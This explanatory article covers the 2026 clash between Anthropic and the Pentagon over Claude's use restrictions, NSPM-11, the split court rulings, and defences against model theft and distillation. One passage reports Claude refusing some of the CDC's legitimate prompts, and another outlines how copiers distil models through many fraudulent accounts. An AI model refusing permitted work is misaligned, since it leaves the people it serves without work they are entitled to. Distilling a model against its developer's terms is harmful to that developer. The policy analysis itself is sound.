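Anthropic did not need anyone's approval to delay its next model in November. A developer has less freedom once the armed forces depend on a model, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's approval. By the time Trump signed it in June 2026, his officials had spent months arguing with Anthropic about who decides what a military AI system may do. They also worried that China would steal the best American models.

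### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

The Defense Department was at first a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The fullest public account of their dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would attack people without a human decision.

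In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

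Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep compromised equipment out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

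The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received its formal designation the same day.

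### What a supplier can control

Michael had set out the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he called the model a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked these questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the use.

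The lawsuit discredited the technical part of the memo. Anthropic supplies the department with a finished model, which runs on other companies' servers. Anthropic said it cannot access the model after delivery, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic has other ways to limit military use, but they work more slowly.

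| Way of limiting military use | Could Anthropic do it? | What the department could do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or alter a model already in use | No, and it cannot read the military's prompts either | Nothing is needed |
| Train refusals into the next version | Yes | Test the new version first, and keep the old one if it fails |
| Forbid a use in the contract | Yes, but it cannot see or block a breach | Renegotiate, or change supplier |
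| Stop supplying new versions | Yes | Keep a second supplier ready |

The department's best argument concerns the second row. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suspected malice. But a similar refusal during a military operation could cost lives, and testers may not find every refusal in advance. Keeping an older version of the model is only a temporary answer, because an army that never updates its models will fall behind one that does.

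The department also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over Amodei. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that officers could call the company for an exception to its limits. If that is right, a commander might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack.

Anthropic replies that some uses of AI are dangerous even when the government orders them. A use may be lawful only because Congress did not anticipate it. For example, agencies might buy location records, photographs and online posts, each legal to obtain, and use a model to combine them into a file on every citizen. Under the "all lawful uses" wording, Anthropic could not have objected on contractual grounds.

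Anthropic's position on weapons resembles a manufacturer's safety warning. Michael's memo unintentionally supports it, because a department that considers the model an unpredictable black box has good reason not to let it choose targets. On surveillance, Anthropic was arguing about what the law should be, which is for Congress to decide. Until Congress does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available, but a weak one, because the department can buy from another supplier.

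### The terms other developers accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the department use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes". It said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it tried to act on them differently. Its published wording forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or the department's policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also runs them only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved.

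Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees. His criticism has some merit on weapons, because the limit depends on the department's own policy, and NSPM-11 later ordered a new version of that policy. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contract.

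The comparison is also awkward for the government, which said it feared that a supplier could interfere with a deployed model. Under the published terms, OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had, because it runs its own safety systems around the model. The important difference was therefore that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, accepted the department's wording.

### Two courts and two laws

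Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the result "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military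 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said the armed forces needed full access to any model built into their sensitive systems.

Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

The final rulings, a month apart, went in opposite directions.

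| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military technology purchases, first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
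| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation, presidential ban and order to contractors all blocked | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The split is partly due to the wording of the two laws. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Under the broader one, it thought Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Using training to change Claude's behavior could count as manipulation.

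Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its published terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it resisted the secretary's demands.

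On free speech, the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Michael's memo supports both readings, because in it he complains about both Anthropic's contract terms and its behaviour in the press. Lin's reading fits the events of 27 February better. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media three days before Michael set out the risk in his memo, and a ban on all commercial dealings with contractors did nothing to protect military systems. The majority's reading is more plausible for the narrower exclusion it upheld, since the department had been demanding the same contract wording from every supplier.

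Neither ruling obliges the department to buy from Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed in May that the department had used a rarely invoked law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures. The majority answered that Claude was also built into contractors' work and that examining each use would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose "a clean break".

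In December 2026 the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the department's systems, but civilian agencies could use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

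Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In the first weeks, more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious companies may therefore go further than the law requires.

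### The contract rules in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, two days after Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Klare sees the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another such dispute.

Agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to keep outsiders from interfering with the AI they depend on. This requirement is based on what a supplier could do, regardless of its intent. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

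Taken literally, the clause covers much more than a refusal to permit certain uses. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, and one that adjusts its filters each week is arguably changing the system. An agency could satisfy the clause by running a fixed copy of the model on government computers, as one nearly did with Claude, but it would then have to find and install safety fixes itself.

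A company with a "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies could lose its contracts, including those on which it is only a subcontractor. Agencies may end a contract for default, if the supplier broke its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The White House did not define how many refusals make a pattern, so a developer that rejects the same clause in two negotiations cannot know whether it has shown one.

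The waivers last at most a year and are meant for needs such as urgent operations, testing, and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Waivers let an agency keep a model it cannot quickly replace, but the one-year limit gives the government regular opportunities to demand better terms.

Congress may find it harder to follow such disputes. On 20 November Trump ordered all federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A senator who wants to know which uses an AI company has refused might therefore have to ask the officials who wanted those uses.

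### A security risk that the government still wanted

Lin found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened in the same meeting to declare Anthropic essential to national security and to declare it a risk. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. In April, press reports indicated that the NSA, part of the department, had begun using Mythos. Officials were still discussing work with the model in sensitive settings when Lin ruled in August.

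These facts are strong evidence that officials did not expect Anthropic to poison its software. They are weaker evidence that officials did not fear depending on Anthropic, because an army would be hurt most by losing the supplier it can least replace. An official with that fear could have considered both compelling Anthropic to supply Claude and excluding Claude, though these are opposite remedies.

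Keeping several suppliers would deal with dependence more cheaply, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from more than one. Suppose that each of two developers has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing its model in a given year. An army that relies on one of them has the same chance of losing its system. If it can switch between them, and their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. The decisions may not be independent, since developers share some objections, but driving a capable supplier out of the market still weakens this protection.

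### Stealing a model and copying one

A foreign state that wants an American model can steal its weights. With suitable computers, it can then run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copy, and loses the advantage it gained through years of research and large amounts of computing power.

A copier can distil a model without breaking into the developer's systems. It opens accounts, sends the model many carefully chosen prompts, and trains its own model on the answers. The copy usually learns only the abilities that the prompts brought out, such as programming, and may not learn them perfectly. Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over using it on another company's model against that company's terms.

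How much someone copying a model can learn depends partly on what its developer reveals. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and those probabilities contain more information than the single word it outputs. Developers can hide the probabilities and the model's step-by-step reasoning, but they must still show customers the answers they pay for.

The best-documented theft cases do not involve a frontier model's weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while involved with technology companies in China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no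 sign that anyone had reached its weights. Both cases concern people who already had permission to be in the building, and firewalls do not keep insiders out.

The evidence of distillation is more extensive. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

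The companies making these accusations compete with the accused and would benefit from restrictions on them. The number of exchanges also does not show how much of Claude's ability the Chinese models gained. By September the US government had taken up the complaint. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) links to an official advisory of 8 September on malicious distillation by AI companies based in China.

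Distillation and theft call for different defences. A paying customer can copy a model's answers even if its weights are kept on isolated machines, while account checks and limits on unusual use don't stop an employee who has access to the weights. A developer that has to divide a fixed budget between the two might reasonably spend more on protecting its weights, because it can close a suspicious account within minutes but can never recover a stolen model.

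### How to make developers more secure

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how the government could get developers to protect their models better. Their employer, RAND, paid for the work from its discretionary funds, which include gifts from Open Philanthropy. They compared seven American schemes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed published research.

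Some developers had made voluntary promises about security, but the researchers doubted that these promises were enough, because companies took inconsistent approaches and competed with one another. The older schemes were based on the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. They worked best when they combined a capable authority, clear requirements, compliance checks and real penalties. When one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to the risk and consulting the companies that must meet them.

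They then compared four approaches for AI. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the first three on AI developers.

| Approach | Who is covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
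| Certification run by industry | Companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that volunteer | Low | Low | Light |

The first approach would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Inspectors would visit developers, government hackers would test their defences, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. A company that fell short could face rising penalties and eventually have to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues consider this the only option with a good chance of stopping a determined state, but also the one most likely to slow innovation.

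They do not name a single best approach. Officials who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe have good reason to choose legal standards, and those who are less worried could accept the lighter options. The administration's position fits this scheme badly, because it has treated Mythos as dangerous enough to justify a worldwide withdrawal, but its main programme against theft, under NSPM-11, is voluntary and falls under the weakest of the four approaches.

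The second approach would be easier to adopt, because the government already has the power to choose its suppliers. Under NSPM-11, companies can lose contracts if they are able to disable military systems. The government could use the same threat to require every developer that sells to it to protect its model weights strongly. The memorandum calls for rigorous security for the AI systems that agencies use, but this may not cover the developer's own computers, where the next model is being trained.

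### Working with the NSA

NSPM-11 offers willing developers partnerships that include threat intelligence and staff vetting. Agencies can also help protect data centres, provide the kind of technical support that arms manufacturers get, and join in security research that companies could not do alone.

On 8 December the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services, which it said were targeting "their models, research, and people". Developers have strong reasons to cooperate, because a company can see strange traffic on its network but may not know that a particular intelligence service is behind it, or that the same service has approached one of its engineers. The agency in turn learns from the company what attackers are trying to steal.

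Governments and developers both want to stop the theft of models, but they would not spend the same amount on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights this year and could halve that by spending $300 million. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $10 billion in damage to security. The company's expected saving is 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, less than it would spend. The whole country's expected saving, including the company's, is 0.05 × $12 billion = $600 million, twice the cost. For the protection to happen, the government would have to pay part of the bill or make the protection compulsory.

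Staff vetting is another source of conflict. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026), the NSA was considering new rules for AI research on cryptography. Researchers might need government security clearances, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Developers might also have to limit commercial customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA responded that its help would let companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence".

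Clearances would slow at least some work. Investigating one person can take months, and with rare exceptions only American citizens qualify. Developers recruit worldwide, so requiring clearances could remove some of their best cryptographers from the projects that need them most. Vetting catches some risks, such as undisclosed ties to a foreign company, and Ding's case shows that such ties matter. But citizens can also sell secrets, so nationality is a poor substitute for checking what each person does.

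The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. A narrower rule would focus on the weights, which few employees need to copy. The earlier RAND study that defined the five security levels recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. A foreign researcher could then work with a model's answers without being able to copy its weights.

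Customers are harder to restrict, because a developer earns its money by letting strangers use its models. Tighter identity checks would make distillation more expensive, but they would also put off honest users and require the developer to collect personal data that could leak. The government may also want to exclude customers the developer considers safe, as when officials objected to some of the foreign organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview. A developer can check a customer's company documents and payment details, but it may need an intelligence agency to tell it who really owns the company. An agency that wants a customer removed should therefore at least tell the developer who the owner is, so that the developer can also look for the customer's other accounts.
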